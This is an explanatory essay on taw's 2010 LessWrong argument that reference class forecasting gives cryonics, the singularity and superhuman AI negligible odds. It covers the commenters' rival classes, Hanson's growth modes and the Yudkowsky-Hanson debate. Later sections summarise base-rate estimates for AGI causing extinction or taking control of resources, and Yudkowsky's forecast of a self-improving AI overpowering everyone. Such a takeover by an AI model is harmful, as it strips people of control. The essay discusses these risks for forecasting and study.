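# taw's "Reference class of the unclassreferenceable" and the forecasting of unprecedented technologies

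## What did taw argue, and on what method does the argument rest?

"Reference class of the unclassreferenceable" is a short essay on forecasting, posted on 8 January 2010 by a contributor writing as taw on LessWrong, a group blog and forum about reasoning better. It discusses cryonics (preserving people at very low temperature after legal death in the hope of later revival), superhuman AI, and the singularity (a drastic break in history caused by technology), which many of the site's readers took seriously.

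LessWrong's writers also recommended taking the outside view, which means forecasting a case from the outcomes of similar past cases and setting its details aside. Reasoning about those details and causes is called the inside view. The strict form of the outside view is reference class forecasting. The forecaster picks a set of similar past cases (the reference class), finds the share that had a given outcome (the base rate) and uses that share as the forecast. taw wrote that cryonics and the singularity have negligible odds by this method. Yet many "fellow rationalists" thought them highly likely or nearly certain, and taw asked how they reconciled that belief with the outside view.

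### The inside and outside views

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman tells the best-known story about the two views in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had an outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take, and the guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other teams had done from the same stage. Fox estimated that about 40 percent had never finished, and he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or more than ten. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and took eight more years to finish the book, which nobody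 ever used.

Fox had known all this when he wrote down his own optimistic estimate, but he hadn't connected it with the team's project. According to Kahneman, the team extrapolated from the chapters it had already written, which were the easier ones and were written when enthusiasm was highest. No one could have listed in advance the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic problems that followed. Other teams' records already reflected mishaps of that kind, so a forecaster who used those records didn't need to foresee any of them.

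Kahneman calls the accuracy of the forecast a fluke that proves nothing, and he expects the outside view to come out roughly right only if the forecaster chooses the reference class properly. He also treats the base rate as a starting point. For example, someone guessing a New York woman's height should start with the average for women in the city, then revise upward on learning that her son is the starting center on his high school basketball team. taw leaves much less room for such adjustments. In the January essay, taw allows that the inside view might reach the right answer with precise enough data, but expects the outside view to come close in almost all such cases anyway.

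The systematic evidence comes from smaller tasks. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing honors theses at the University of Waterloo and asked when they would submit. Their best guesses averaged 33.9 days. The students who finished took an average of 55.5 days, and four others still hadn't submitted two semesters later. Fewer than a third submitted by their best-guess date, and fewer than half submitted by the date they had predicted if everything went as poorly as it possibly could.

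In a later experiment in the same paper, some participants had to connect their past experience with the new forecast, and their optimism disappeared. This directly supports the outside view, but two other results complicate it. The thesis students' guesses correlated strongly (0.77) with the actual times, so students who expected to take longer generally did. A forecaster who discarded the guesses and gave every student the class average would have lost that information. And when Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict other people's completion times, the observers drew more on past experience and overestimated how long the work would take.

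LessWrong's debaters usually cited two other studies, which they knew from *Planning Fallacy*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded the site. In one, Buehler's group asked people to describe in detail where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping. These people expected, on average, to finish more than a week before Christmas. Others, who only gave a date, expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before. In the other study, Japanese students expected to hand in their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked about similar work in the past, they said they had finished it one day before the deadline.

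The shopping study supports taw less than its fame suggests, because neither group consulted a past record. It shows that picturing a plan in detail makes people more hopeful but no faster. The people who just named a date were off by only a day. The essay study does compare a forecast with a past record, and the record was much more accurate.

LessWrong writers credit the essay figures to Buehler, Griffin and Ross's 2002 chapter *Inside the Planning Fallacy*, which also covers public works. By then, Boston's Central Artery/Tunnel expressway, originally due to open in 1999, was on course to open five years late at double its original budget. The method is easy to use for theses, essays and roads because there are plenty of earlier ones and people mostly agree on what they are. Even so, Buehler and colleagues had warned in 1994 that past experiences can seem too different from one another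 for people to compare them meaningfully.

taw was in effect asking the site's readers to follow the site's own advice on the subjects they cared about most. In *Planning Fallacy*, Yudkowsky had advised asking how long similar projects had taken and accepting the answer, however hideously long it sounded: "This answer is true. Deal with it." He limited this advice to projects broadly similar to earlier ones, and he later argued that the planning results do not carry over to inventions without precedent.

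### The argument and the three ways out

taw did not lay the argument out in steps. Put into premises and a conclusion, it runs as follows.

1. The outcomes of past cases that are alike in some essential way are a far more reliable guide than reasoning about the particulars of the new case, even when the right class is hard to identify.
2. Cryonics belongs with things that promise eternal or very long life. That class is huge and has a success rate of 0 percent.
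3. Cryonics also belongs with predictions that depend on "technology which isn't even remotely here". Their success rate is "ridiculously tiny", though perhaps above zero.
4. The singularity belongs with "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil". That class is huge too, and its success rate is 0 percent.
5. Superhuman AI belongs with beliefs in almost omnipotent beings, good or evil. Their success rate is 0 percent.
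6. No convincing reference class makes cryonics, the singularity or superhuman AI highly probable.
7. Therefore a person who trusts the outside view should give all of them very low odds.

taw doesn't say which belief the class of omnipotent beings applies to, but superhuman AI is the obvious candidate. On premise 6, taw reports not being able to think of any class in which cryonics does well, and for the other beliefs only doubts that readers will find one. "Millenarian prophecy" would be a fair paraphrase of the class in premise 4, but taw uses neither word, and taw's phrase doesn't limit the class to religion.

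The argument depends mostly on the success rates, but taw supports them only with the word "huge", giving no list or count of past promises or prophecies. Fox, by contrast, had particular teams in mind and could say what had become of each. The count matters because a run of failures is weaker evidence than it seems. If one belief in twenty came true, and the cases were independent, a sample of twenty would still contain no successes about 36 percent of the time. For a sample of a hundred, the figure would be less than 1 percent. Readers had to trust that taw's classes contained enough cases, and similar enough ones, to count as the larger sample.

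taw was also arguing against two opinions at once. The essay objects to people who put the chances far above negligible and to people who are nearly certain. A long record of failure is a serious problem for anyone who is nearly certain that cryonics will work. Someone who gives it one chance in twenty can grant that most such promises fail, and has already allowed for it.

taw saw three ways to resolve the conflict:

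- Accept the outside view's verdict and assign very low probabilities. taw did this, and called it biting the bullet.
- Find a convincing reference class in which cryonics, the singularity and superhuman AI are highly probable. taw invited readers to try in the comments.
- Identify a kind of situation in which the outside view is "consistently and spectacularly wrong", the data are too poor for precise prediction, and people nonetheless think they can predict reliably.

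taw phrased the last of these as a question and left it open. When commenters pressed the point, taw replied that the outside view might well be a bad way to analyze some situations, and that the essay was "a question on what this class might look like" and on how anyone could tell that a situation belonged to it. Critics in the thread soon charged taw with assuming that nothing ever happens for the first time. As a description of where taw's own estimates came out, that is close to the mark. As a description of the essay it is unfair, since taw had asked readers to describe the exceptions.

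But the question leaves out anyone who thinks that past cases reveal little about superhuman AI and that no other method can predict it reliably either. Such a reader has no reason to settle on very low odds or on high ones, and fits none of taw's three descriptions.

### The earlier post on predictions of doom

Six weeks earlier, on 25 November 2009, taw had tried out much of this reasoning in *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*. taw started from the economist Robin Hanson's remark that mainstream scientists are usually right and contrarians usually wrong. taw liked this rule because it spares people the details of a dispute, but had trouble applying it to climate science. By taw's reasoning, climate research deserves great trust if it is classed as mainstream science, but far less if it is classed as "highly politicized science". And if climate scientists are "science-y Doomsday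 predictors", taw wrote, they are almost certainly wrong, because not one scientific prediction of doom had come true. taw cited Paul Ehrlich's predictions about overpopulation and Matt Simmons's about peak oil as examples.

In the comments, taw extended the list of failed predictions of doom to include nuclear and biological war, shortages of food, water, phosphorus, guano and whale oil, pandemics of flu and AIDS, mass terrorism, and takeovers by barbarians, Catholics, Communists and Muslims. Almost none of these, taw claimed, had brought the mass suffering and collapse of civilization that people predicted. This is a demanding test for a prediction to pass. AIDS had killed tens of millions by 2009, and it counts as a failed prediction only because civilization survived.

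Other readers contested the record. One pointed out that Ehrlich and Simmons had impressed the mainstream media, and asked when the scientific literature had ever reached a consensus on catastrophic overpopulation. Stuart Armstrong argued that the science behind such warnings was often right (population did rise, and fishing fleets did destroy fish stocks), but that the forecasters underestimated how well people would adapt. taw answered that the doom was the core of the prediction and the rest was irrelevant.

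In the thread under *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, a commenter called SilasBarta objected that people living shortly before a final catastrophe would look back on the same clean record. taw replied that this applies only to disasters that either kill everyone or don't happen at all. taw argued that most disasters come in a range of sizes, so if nuclear war had a real chance of destroying humanity, the world should also have seen limited nuclear wars that killed millions every few years. That is a fair answer for wars and famines, but not for a danger that has no smaller version. SilasBarta also disputed that the record was clean, since Rome and other civilizations had lost technology.

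January's class, "new world, be it good or evil", seems to have grown out of November's class of failed dooms, with hopeful predictions added to the grim ones. Adding them creates a problem for taw, who had written in November that cornucopians, the people who expect growing abundance, "were virtually always right", and had told another commenter that "things will stay just the same" would have been a horrible predictor for the previous forty years. So taw never believed that the future would look like the past. But if large improvements are common and new worlds never arrive, the 0 percent figure depends on how one separates a large improvement from a new world, and taw did not say how.

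In the November thread, Hanson proposed testing the rules of thumb against data on past disputes. The data would record features of each disputed topic, such as politicization, and who turned out to be right. taw presented no such data with the January rates.

taw's November post also includes the objection that critics would soon use against taw. taw wrote that anyone who thought hard enough could find plausible reference classes for any conclusion, and that this problem goes away only when people agree on the classes in advance, as they can when forecasting the cost of public projects. taw closed by asking whether this rules out reference class forecasting as a general technique. Yudkowsky, who called such disputes "reference class tennis", advised looking inside the thing itself. taw answered that "even fairly bad" reference class analysis beats the best inside view anyone can realistically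 expect. By January, taw conceded only that finding the right class "might sometimes be difficult". The three classes for climate science had given three different answers, but the classes taw picked for cryonics and the singularity all gave nearly the same answer, so the January essay didn't need a rule for choosing among them.

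## Which past cases count as similar, and what odds do they give?

### What a record of no successes shows

taw's 0 percent doesn't follow from a clean record of failure. The classic formula for turning such a record into odds is the rule of succession, which comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It assumes that every success rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally plausible before any results come in. After n independent cases with no successes, it puts the chance of success in the next case at 1/(n + 2). In effect, the forecaster adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

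Another common starting assumption, Beta(0.5, 0.5), puts more weight on rates close to 0 or 100 percent. It amounts to adding half a success and half a failure to the data, so n cases with no successes give a probability of 0.5/(n + 1).

For 20 failures, Laplace's rule gives 1/22, or 4.5 percent, and the alternative gives 2.4 percent. For 1,000 failures, they give 0.1 percent and 0.05 percent. The choice of formula changes the answer by a factor of about two, while going from 20 cases to 1,000 changes it by a factor of more than forty. An estimate of one in twenty for cryonics is close to what Laplace's rule gives if taw's class holds 20 independent cases, but about fifty times too high if it holds 1,000.

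taw knew that the number of cases mattered. In the thread under *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, a commenter called AngryParsley pointed out that very little changed between the death of the dinosaurs and 50,000 years ago, so a forecaster using that stretch as a reference class would have missed all of human civilization. taw replied that the method gives chances and not certainties, and that the chance of an event more extreme than any before it depends on the sample size. The arithmetic is simple. If eleven cases come in random order, the last one is the most extreme of the lot one time in eleven. With 1,001 cases, it is one time in 1,001.

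taw then added, in parentheses, that samples are "almost never close to being independent" and that exact numbers are hard to work out. That aside does a lot of damage to the essay. Suppose a hundred preachers take a date for the end of the world from the same book of scripture. If the book is no guide to the future, all hundred fail together, and an observer has learned about one book. Alchemists looking for an elixir of life likewise failed for a shared reason, since none of them knew any modern biology. A thousand promises that trace back to twenty sources are worth something closer to twenty cases than a thousand, and taw never estimated how many sources there were.

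Some promises may not belong in the count. The commenter ChristianKl noted that no outside observer can check whether a dead person has eternal life in heaven. taw's 0 percent therefore includes promises whose outcomes nobody has seen. Excluding them leaves fewer attempts to defeat death, though the record is still dismal.

The sociologist James Hughes had made a similar comparison in a scholarly chapter in 2008, *Millennial Tendencies in Responses to Apocalyptic Threats*, which likens hopes and fears about the singularity to religious expectations of a new age. Hughes writes about the habits of mind that such beliefs encourage. Those habits may be a reason to distrust the believers, but they don't show how often such beliefs have turned out to be true.

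### The commenters' rival classes

A commenter called Roko suggested that reference classes work because sorting cases by visible features also tends to sort them by the hidden features that determine what happens. taw sorted cryonics by its promise of a very long life, which groups it with religious afterlives and alchemy. Roko wrote that cryonics does better if we instead sort medical procedures by whether they have an accepted scientific theory behind them.

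Rolf Andreassen proposed a class of technologies for recovering from what people once considered irreversible death, with heart transplants, CPR and defibrillators as the successes. He then objected to his own proposal because all three deal with the heart, which is basically a pump, whereas cryonics has to save the information in a brain. Someone else offered a brain example, people who recover after as much as an hour without air in icy water. But none of these examples involves repairing a brain's network of neurons, and nobody gave Andreassen one that did when he asked.

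Yudkowsky's example was the Wright brothers, whose work belonged to the class of attempts at heavier-than-air flight. Another commenter, Technologos, listed penicillin, vaccination, agriculture, factories and computers.

cousin_it spotted the trouble with most of these. taw had asked about classes of predictions, and it is "easy to believe in penicillin after it's been invented." Anyone can draw up a list of inventions that changed the world by looking back and picking the ones that did. Such a list leaves out the cures and machines that people promised and never delivered, so it can't give a success rate. A class of predictions has to include every similar forecast made in advance, failures and all.

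Powered flight meets this test best. People predicted it and failed at it for a long time before anyone succeeded. In 1901 the astronomer Simon Newcomb still thought the case against long-distance flight with known materials and forces was about as complete as a physical demonstration could be. *Will Cryonics Work?*, an article defending cryonics, quotes him as a warning to skeptics. But CronoDAS, another commenter, pointed out that perpetual motion machines had the same record of failure as airplanes in 1901, and they still don't work. So flight shows that a technology can succeed after a long run of failures, but not how often this happens.

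The revival class is weaker. Andreassen described it as a class of predictions, but its examples are treatments that worked. They do show that doctors have moved the line between reversible and irreversible death, which is some reason to doubt a class that groups cryonics with the elixir of life.

The Industrial Revolution is a more awkward case for taw. A commenter called Cyan said that a new world did follow it. taw answered that these were slow changes that added up, whereas believers in the singularity expect a new world to arrive suddenly. Carl Shulman replied that industrialization was sudden by the standards of what came before. It is a counterexample to the claim that new worlds never arrive, but a much weaker example of a successful prediction. One reader argued that the industrialists understood that a way of life was ending, but recognizing a change already under way is easier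 than forecasting it.

Yudkowsky came closest to what taw had asked for when he named people who saw something unprecedented coming: Leo Szilard on the nuclear standoff, and Ted Nelson and Eric Drexler on the Internet. He had just suggested that a commenter called Larks might have cherry-picked long-range successes for the outside view. Larks had written that people repeatedly feared coal, food or oil would run out, yet the economy kept growing at 2 or 3 percent a year. Yudkowsky's own examples were no less cherry-picked, because he chose people who had been right.

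He also gave taw a mock reference class, "beliefs the future will be just like the past", assigned it a success rate of zero, and ended with "PONG". The parody is fair, because he built the class just as taw had, from a broad label and a round number with no list of cases behind them. But it fails as an argument, because taw hadn't predicted that nothing would change. As cousin_it pointed out elsewhere in the thread, the opposite of "a singularity will occur" is that this particular change won't occur, and any other kind of change still could.

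### Hanson's growth modes

Larks also replied to Yudkowsky that airplanes and nuclear weapons, though dramatic, had not changed the economy's long-run growth rate. Larks conceded that the Industrial Revolution might be a better counterexample. Robin Hanson had already built a reference class from events like it that did change the growth rate.

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) modeled two million years of world output as a handful of long eras, or growth modes, each with a steady doubling time. He then asked what the next change of mode would look like if it resembled the earlier ones. He fitted two versions of the model, and also included the growth of the largest animal brains as a possible earlier mode.

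| Mode | Doubling time, simple version | Doubling time, preferred version |
|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | 34 million years |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed mode | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

The simple version of the estimate leaves out the unnamed mode. Farming doubled output about 267 times as fast as hunting did, and industry about 57 times as fast as farming. If the next mode speeds up growth by one of those factors, the doubling time would fall from 15 years to about three weeks or three months.

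Hanson got one to two weeks because he started from a different figure for industry. The simple version adds the modes together, while his preferred version has each mode give way gradually to the next. In his version, the world is still moving from farming to industry, and the doubling time, which was 15 years in the late twentieth century, is still falling toward 6.3 years. The past speed-ups are by factors of about 150 (brains to hunting), 246 (hunting to farming) and 144 (farming to industry). Dividing 6.3 years by each gives Hanson's forecasts of 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

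In a popular essay that Hal Finney reposted to a mailing list in 2004, Hanson rounded these numbers to six years and speed-ups of 150 to 300, which gave a doubling time of seven to sixteen days. A later version, IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, returns to 15 years and uses speed-ups of 60 to 250. Its stated doubling time is "a week to a month", but those inputs give three weeks to three months.

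Hanson called his estimate remarkably precise, but the precision depends on choices he could easily have made differently. The unnamed mode in the simple version, which began to dominate around 1730, is hard to interpret, and he suspected it was only there to smooth the curve. If it counts as a real mode, it adds speed-ups by factors of about 15 and about 4 to the list of past cases, and the next doubling time could be one year or four. His preferred version also did worse in a test on past data. When he refitted both versions using only figures up to 1900 and projected growth over the twentieth century, the simple version gave a 35-fold increase in output, close to the actual 37-fold, and the preferred one gave 22-fold.

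The class also has very few cases. People have been through two changes of mode, or three if the evolution of brains counts, and Hanson admits that brain size doesn't translate directly into economic output. The hunting figure rests on a few rough estimates of prehistoric population. By taw's own rule, a forecaster using a class this small should be open to extreme surprises in either direction.

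More important for taw's argument, Hanson's figures of weeks and months assume that a new growth mode arrives, and he doesn't derive a probability that one will. To estimate the date, he assumed that modes last for similar numbers of doublings. His preferred version gave 1976 or 1996 based on the two human precedents, both already past when he wrote. Other ways of counting gave dates between 2067 and 2120. His class also contains only the changes that did transform growth. Hanson notes that fire, writing, printing, electricity and hundreds of other major innovations didn't change the growth rate. A forecaster therefore gets a low number for how often a major innovation starts a new growth mode, which suits taw, but an enormous one for how large the change is when it comes, which suits taw's critics.

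Hanson, too, supplemented the pattern with a causal explanation. In the essay that Finney passed on, Hanson wrote that it was hard to take seriously an economy doubling every week or two without some account of how that could happen. He proposed that machines would replace human labor, which earned about 70 percent of world income. Yudkowsky objected that growth rates from earlier eras needn't carry over once the causes of growth change.

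### Reference class tennis

taw and Hanson both took the outside view of the singularity, and one found negligible odds while the other found a plausible event within a century. This is the reference class tennis that Yudkowsky had complained about, with each side hitting back a class that suits it. Philosophers had met the problem long before. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, whom *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) quotes, observed in 1949 that one event fits into many classes, and that these yield different probabilities.

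In an example from the LessWrong page *inside outside view*, one forecaster compares the Internet with the invention of agriculture, and another compares it with television and other recent communications technologies. Each thinks the choice is obvious, and neither has a way to persuade the other. According to *Multitudinous outside views*, a forecaster needs some idea of which events are similar before looking up a base rate, so the forecast still depends on personal judgment in choosing the class.

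Yudkowsky thought the outside view worked well only when there were a dozen or so past examples that differed from the new case no more than they differed from one another. Christmas shopping passes this test easily. A superhuman AI differs from a prophet's god, a steam engine or a growth mode more than most Christmases differ from one another. By that standard, none of the classes in the dispute deserves much trust, though others still hoped to make the method work.

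In a comment on *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, cousin_it suggested intersecting the competing classes. Another reader had imagined a hiker meeting a bear, which belongs both to land mammals, most of which are harmless, and to carnivorous predators, most of which are dangerous. The intersection, carnivorous land mammals, is a better guide than either class, and it contains plenty of animals to study. But if a forecaster looks for promises of long life that have a scientific theory behind them and depend on preserving a brain for later repair, hardly anything is left except cryonics. For a class with no past cases, Laplace's rule and the Beta(0.5, 0.5) version both give 50 percent, which is just their starting assumption.

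A second remedy is to accept only classes that are hard to vary. The commenter who proposed this complained that forecasters have so many features to choose from that they might as well name the class "Things that are likely possible". The rule excludes taw's class for cryonics as well as the critics' classes. Jonii, another commenter, easily reversed taw's verdict by grouping cryonics with technologies for preserving things people want to keep, which have a good record. But some quite simple classes pass the rule and still give different odds, such as promises of immortality and medical procedures with a scientific basis. To decide which of them is the natural one, a forecaster needs to know which features affect the outcome, and that takes some understanding of causes.

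The remaining option is to use many classes at once. SilasBarta suggested in the November thread that a forecaster could adjust the odds for each class in turn, then discount for overlap between them. In 2023 Zach Freitas-Groff tried something similar on a large scale in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, but by averaging. He looked for base rates for two outcomes of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI): human extinction, and AI control of resources that people would otherwise have. The classes gave these averages for extinction over fifty years:

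| Reference class | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Species that died out after a more capable species appeared | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% |
| Consumer products with a serious defect | 2.3% |
| Harmful incidents with existing AI systems | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | 0.005% |

For control of resources, Freitas-Groff also looked at how much of the world's land and living matter humans have taken over, how much governments and corporations own or spend, how often major inventions transform society, and how much work existing AI could automate. In the overall averages, Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the emergence of more capable species, followed by known extinction threats. The other classes get far less weight because Freitas-Groff finds them less informative.

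The resulting prior (the starting probability before considering the details of AI) for extinction by 2070 lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. The geometric mean of the estimates, which very small values pull down sharply, is about 0.03 percent, while the arithmetic mean is about 4 percent. The prior for AI control of resources is much larger, between 5 and 60 percent, with averages of 16 to 26 percent. It mixes two kinds of quantity, since some reference classes supply a share of resources and others the probability of a transformation.

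Even people who agree to use species as the reference class can get very different odds, depending on which species they count. About half of the species of very large land animals died out after humans arrived, so counting only humans gives a base rate of 50 percent. Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven species of great ape, so averaging over all eight gives about 6 percent. Averaging over 450 species of primate gives 0.1 percent.

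The estimate from earlier inventions has the same problem as taw's record of zero successes, because no invention has yet killed everyone. Freitas-Groff uses the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior and gets between 0.6 and 6.3 percent, roughly what the formula gives for eighty cases and seven cases respectively. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that the answer depends heavily on the prior. Even if the extinction rate were nearly one in two, there would be about a 1 percent chance of seeing no extinctions in seven cases.

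Yudkowsky had complained that people appeal to the outside view to shut down discussion. Freitas-Groff replies that base rates should start the discussion, and encourages readers to adjust them. On "reference class tennis", in which each side insists on its own reference class, Freitas-Groff argues that some classes are more plausible than others and that the spread of estimates is informative. Comparing the estimates also shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. Anyone who expects doom, for example, is probably relying on what humans did to other animals.

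That answers the first complaint well and the second only partly. Most of the classes count against better-than-even odds of extinction, and they also give little support for calling the risk zero. But between those limits, the highest estimate is more than 1,600 times the lowest, and the weights that narrow the range are Freitas-Groff's own judgments of similarity.

The study is mostly about what superhuman AI would do once it existed, and it doesn't estimate when that would be. Tom Davidson's 2021 report on semi-informative priors adapts Laplace's rule to estimate when an unprecedented event will happen. It treats each year since AI research began in 1956 as a failed attempt at AGI. Laplace's rule would have given even odds of success in the first year, which Davidson considered far too high. He therefore used reference classes such as ambitious research projects to choose a lower starting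 chance. If that chance is 1/k, then after n years of failure the chance for the following year is 1/(k + n). A starting chance of 1 in 300 falls only to 1 in 365 after 65 years without success. Davidson also counted attempts by the amount of research or computing power instead of calendar years, which raises the odds for years when investment grows quickly.

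## Can reasoning about causes do better when nothing similar has happened?

Yudkowsky proposed asking how superhuman AI would work instead of what it resembles. Years before taw's essay, in a 2005 mailing list message, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, he reserved the term "outside view" for cases with a dozen or so close precedents. He called selecting analogies to support an argument "a whole different ballgame".

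### Three kinds of problem

Yudkowsky's *The Outside View's Domain* (2008) develops the point in a dialogue responding to a post in which Hanson told readers to expect excuses for ignoring his growth modes. Plato's *Phaedo* contains an argument that waking comes from sleep and sleep from waking, so the living must likewise come from the dead, and souls therefore survive in Hades. Yudkowsky's Plato defends this by saying that anyone who objects that death is different from sleep is taking the inside view, which research has shown does worse. The other speaker, Phaecrinon, answers that Kahneman compared things almost as alike as flips of the same coin, whereas sleep and death have different mechanisms.

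Phaecrinon then separates three situations:

- Engineers who understand every part precisely can predict a whole that nobody has built before. Very few arrangements of metal, tubes and fuel will land on the Moon, so the engineers of the first landing must have calculated in advance which ones would.
- Sometimes many people have attempted the same task, nobody can calculate the details, and planners tend to be optimistic. Past results then predict better than plans do, as with textbooks and Christmas shopping.
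- A process may be new or poorly understood, with different internal causes from the things people compare it to. Resemblance is then a poor guide. Life might be like the cycle of sleep and waking, or like a candle that burns out and stays out.

People who look for comparisons to a strange new process end up in reference class tennis, but people who argue about its mechanisms at least make claims that evidence could test. Phaecrinon calls reasoning about how such a process works internally a Difficult Problem, and arguing from surface resemblances a Hopeless Problem.

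Yudkowsky gives Plato some good replies. Plato says that a poor outside view may still be the best estimate available. He also says that if nobody had ever written a textbook, the first author would have reasoned that shoppers face traffic and crowds while a writer controls the work, and would have expected to finish early. The inside view would then have got even the direction wrong, although it is supposed to be good at predicting direction. Phaecrinon grants that neither view may work for some problems.

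### Moore's law with faster engineers

Five months later, Yudkowsky named the method in *The Weak Inside View*. He wrote that for things that are new "under the Sun", a forecaster can picture the causes at work and draw loose conclusions about the direction of change, but only where the arguments strongly favor one side. He was especially wary of assuming that a trend would continue after its causes changed.

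Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, which he took to happen every eighteen months. Human engineers, thinking at the speed of human neurons, produced that trend. He imagined better-designed minds running a million times faster taking over the work. The futurist Ray Kurzweil extended his curves smoothly past that point, until $1,000 buys a billion times human brainpower. On such a curve, the ten years after the takeover bring six or seven doublings, about a hundredfold gain, the same as any earlier ten years. But the new engineers would have had ten million years of thinking time. Yudkowsky argued that progress ought to speed up, and said he would be "downright indignant" if it were slower than under human engineers.

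Yudkowsky gave no new doubling time. Dividing eighteen months by a million gives 47 seconds, but that assumes thinking time is the only thing limiting chipmakers. He acknowledged that computing power might instead rise rapidly to the limits of physics and stop. He accepted extending the 2008 trend to 2015, because the same sort of engineers would still be producing it.

A commenter called Russell replied that chip designers already used more machine intelligence in every generation, yet the doubling time hadn't shortened. He said the easy improvements had already been made and the remaining problems were harder, which people understood only in hindsight. He added that people who bet against the graph had failed, and gave Ted Nelson and his hypertext project Xanadu as an example, though Yudkowsky later cited Nelson as someone who foresaw the Internet. Russell was right that rising difficulty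 can cancel out rising effort. But it would be an odd coincidence if it cancelled out a millionfold increase and left the doubling time at eighteen months.

The example is persuasive, but it starts from the arrival of minds a million times faster than ours, and taw was asking how likely such minds are. Yudkowsky's forecast was also far more specific than "faster engineers make faster progress". He expected a single AI to improve itself until it overpowered everyone else. Hanson put the chance of a sudden takeover by one hand-coded AI below 1 percent, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent. There are few arguments against the claim about faster engineers, but there are plenty on both sides about whether the gains would stay inside one machine or spread through the economy, so by Yudkowsky's own rule the weak inside view shouldn't settle that question.

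### Hanson's defense of abstractions

Hanson didn't accept that he was relying on surface resemblances. His *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, written during the same 2008 debate, uses a hammer as an example. Its mass and volume matter to someone packing a tool kit, its color and texture to someone decorating a wall, and its length and conductivity to someone standing in a lightning storm. None of these features is deep or shallow in itself. He argued that two very different things can be usefully compared if an abstraction fits both and bears on the question. He took his abstractions from research on economic growth, which he said thousands of researchers had vetted over decades. Yudkowsky had developed his own, which few other analysts used.

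Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had used causal reasoning to choose his abstractions. People see at once that a thin ten-foot pin is a nuisance in a tool kit, despite its small mass and volume, because they picture someone trying to pack it. He also distinguished two ways of predicting that hemlock will kill Socrates. We can note that it killed other people, or we can work out from its chemistry that it will disrupt the junction between nerve and muscle. The second method would be possible even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock.

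The hemlock example works because chemists have observed many organic molecules. In 2008, nobody knew the parts of a self-improving AI nearly as well. Yudkowsky's grandest example, the origin of life, has a similar weakness. He wrote that the first self-copying molecule broke so sharply with everything before it that only a causal model could have revealed it, not extrapolation. He then admitted that he probably wouldn't have guessed it himself. The example is a good one of comparison failing, but nobody used causal reasoning to predict the origin of life.

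Hanson also said that comparisons become harder as things differ more, but that he saw no sharp point at which they stop being useful. Phaecrinon had said much the same, arguing that what we know of sleeping humans supports inferences about another human better than about a cat, and about a cat better than about death. Both therefore accepted that comparisons weaken gradually, but they disagreed about how weak they are for AI. Hanson was less certain of his series than his critics suggested, and gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that it wouldn't continue roughly as before.

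### The reply to taw

Yudkowsky answered taw on 24 February 2010, about seven weeks after the essay, in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. He objected to people calling out "Outside view!" to signal that further argument is foolish. Ending an argument can be reasonable, for instance when replicated experiments have settled the matter, and he thought this was true of forecasts about homework.

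To show why, he invented a student who planned to finish three assignments 10, 9 and 10 days early and finished them 1, 1 and 2 days early. The student now promises to finish the next one 8 days early. A sensible forecaster predicts one day early and ignores the reasons why this time will be different. The forecaster can learn from the record both when this student finishes work and how unreliable the student's plans are, because the assignments are similar, like balls drawn from "the same barrel".

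Yudkowsky then set out the evidence about self-improving AI in the same way. The evidence was Hanson's doubling times for animal brains, hunters, farmers and industry. Yudkowsky found the extrapolation interesting, though he didn't believe it. He found no support in the doubling times for the further claim that considering other arguments would make the estimate worse. The support for that claim came from the planning studies, which were about homework and shopping.

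This is a strong objection to taw, who had no records like the student's. A forecaster could still use taw's classes as rough evidence, but the planning studies give no reason to rank those classes above every argument about how AI would work.

Yudkowsky offered his own reference class, made up of the origin of life and the rise of human design. Judging by that class, people who expect things to go on much as before end up looking "pathetically overconservative". He didn't trust this class either. If one AI pulled far ahead of the rest of the world, people would say afterward that it had been like the origin of life. If the whole economy sped up, they would compare it to agriculture, and if nothing happened, to the apocalypse of Daniel.

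In the comments, Yudkowsky and Hanson ran into the same problem when they discussed aliens. Hanson thought the obvious outside view of a meeting with aliens was the record of earlier contacts. Yudkowsky asked why it wasn't the trend toward more peaceful contact as technology advances, which would predict extremely peaceful aliens. He suspected that people choose a conclusion first and then look for a reference class that supports it.

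Hanson objected that he had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's arguments and hadn't tried to halt discussion. Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson usually didn't, but said that one of Hanson's posts had, and that taw had tried it "even more blatantly". Another commenter said that predicting someone's evidence will be weak is different from refusing to hear it.

*“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* says taw wanted belief in the singularity "dismissed out of hand", which is about half right. taw invited counterexamples and stayed to answer them, which people trying to close a discussion don't usually do, but restricted what counted as an answer. When a reader argued that brains are made of matter and that humans are probably not the most powerful intelligences possible, taw replied that these were "fine arguments, but they all take the inside view". For a technology with no close precedent, excluding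 inside-view arguments rules out most of what anyone could know about it.

### Evidence for the weak inside view

taw had already put the hardest question to Yudkowsky in November 2009, in the thread under *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*. Where neither the outside view nor precise engineering calculation applies, taw asked, is there any evidence that the weak inside view does considerably better than chance? taw doubted it. Hanson was "pretty skeptical" too, but said he would defer to systematic data.

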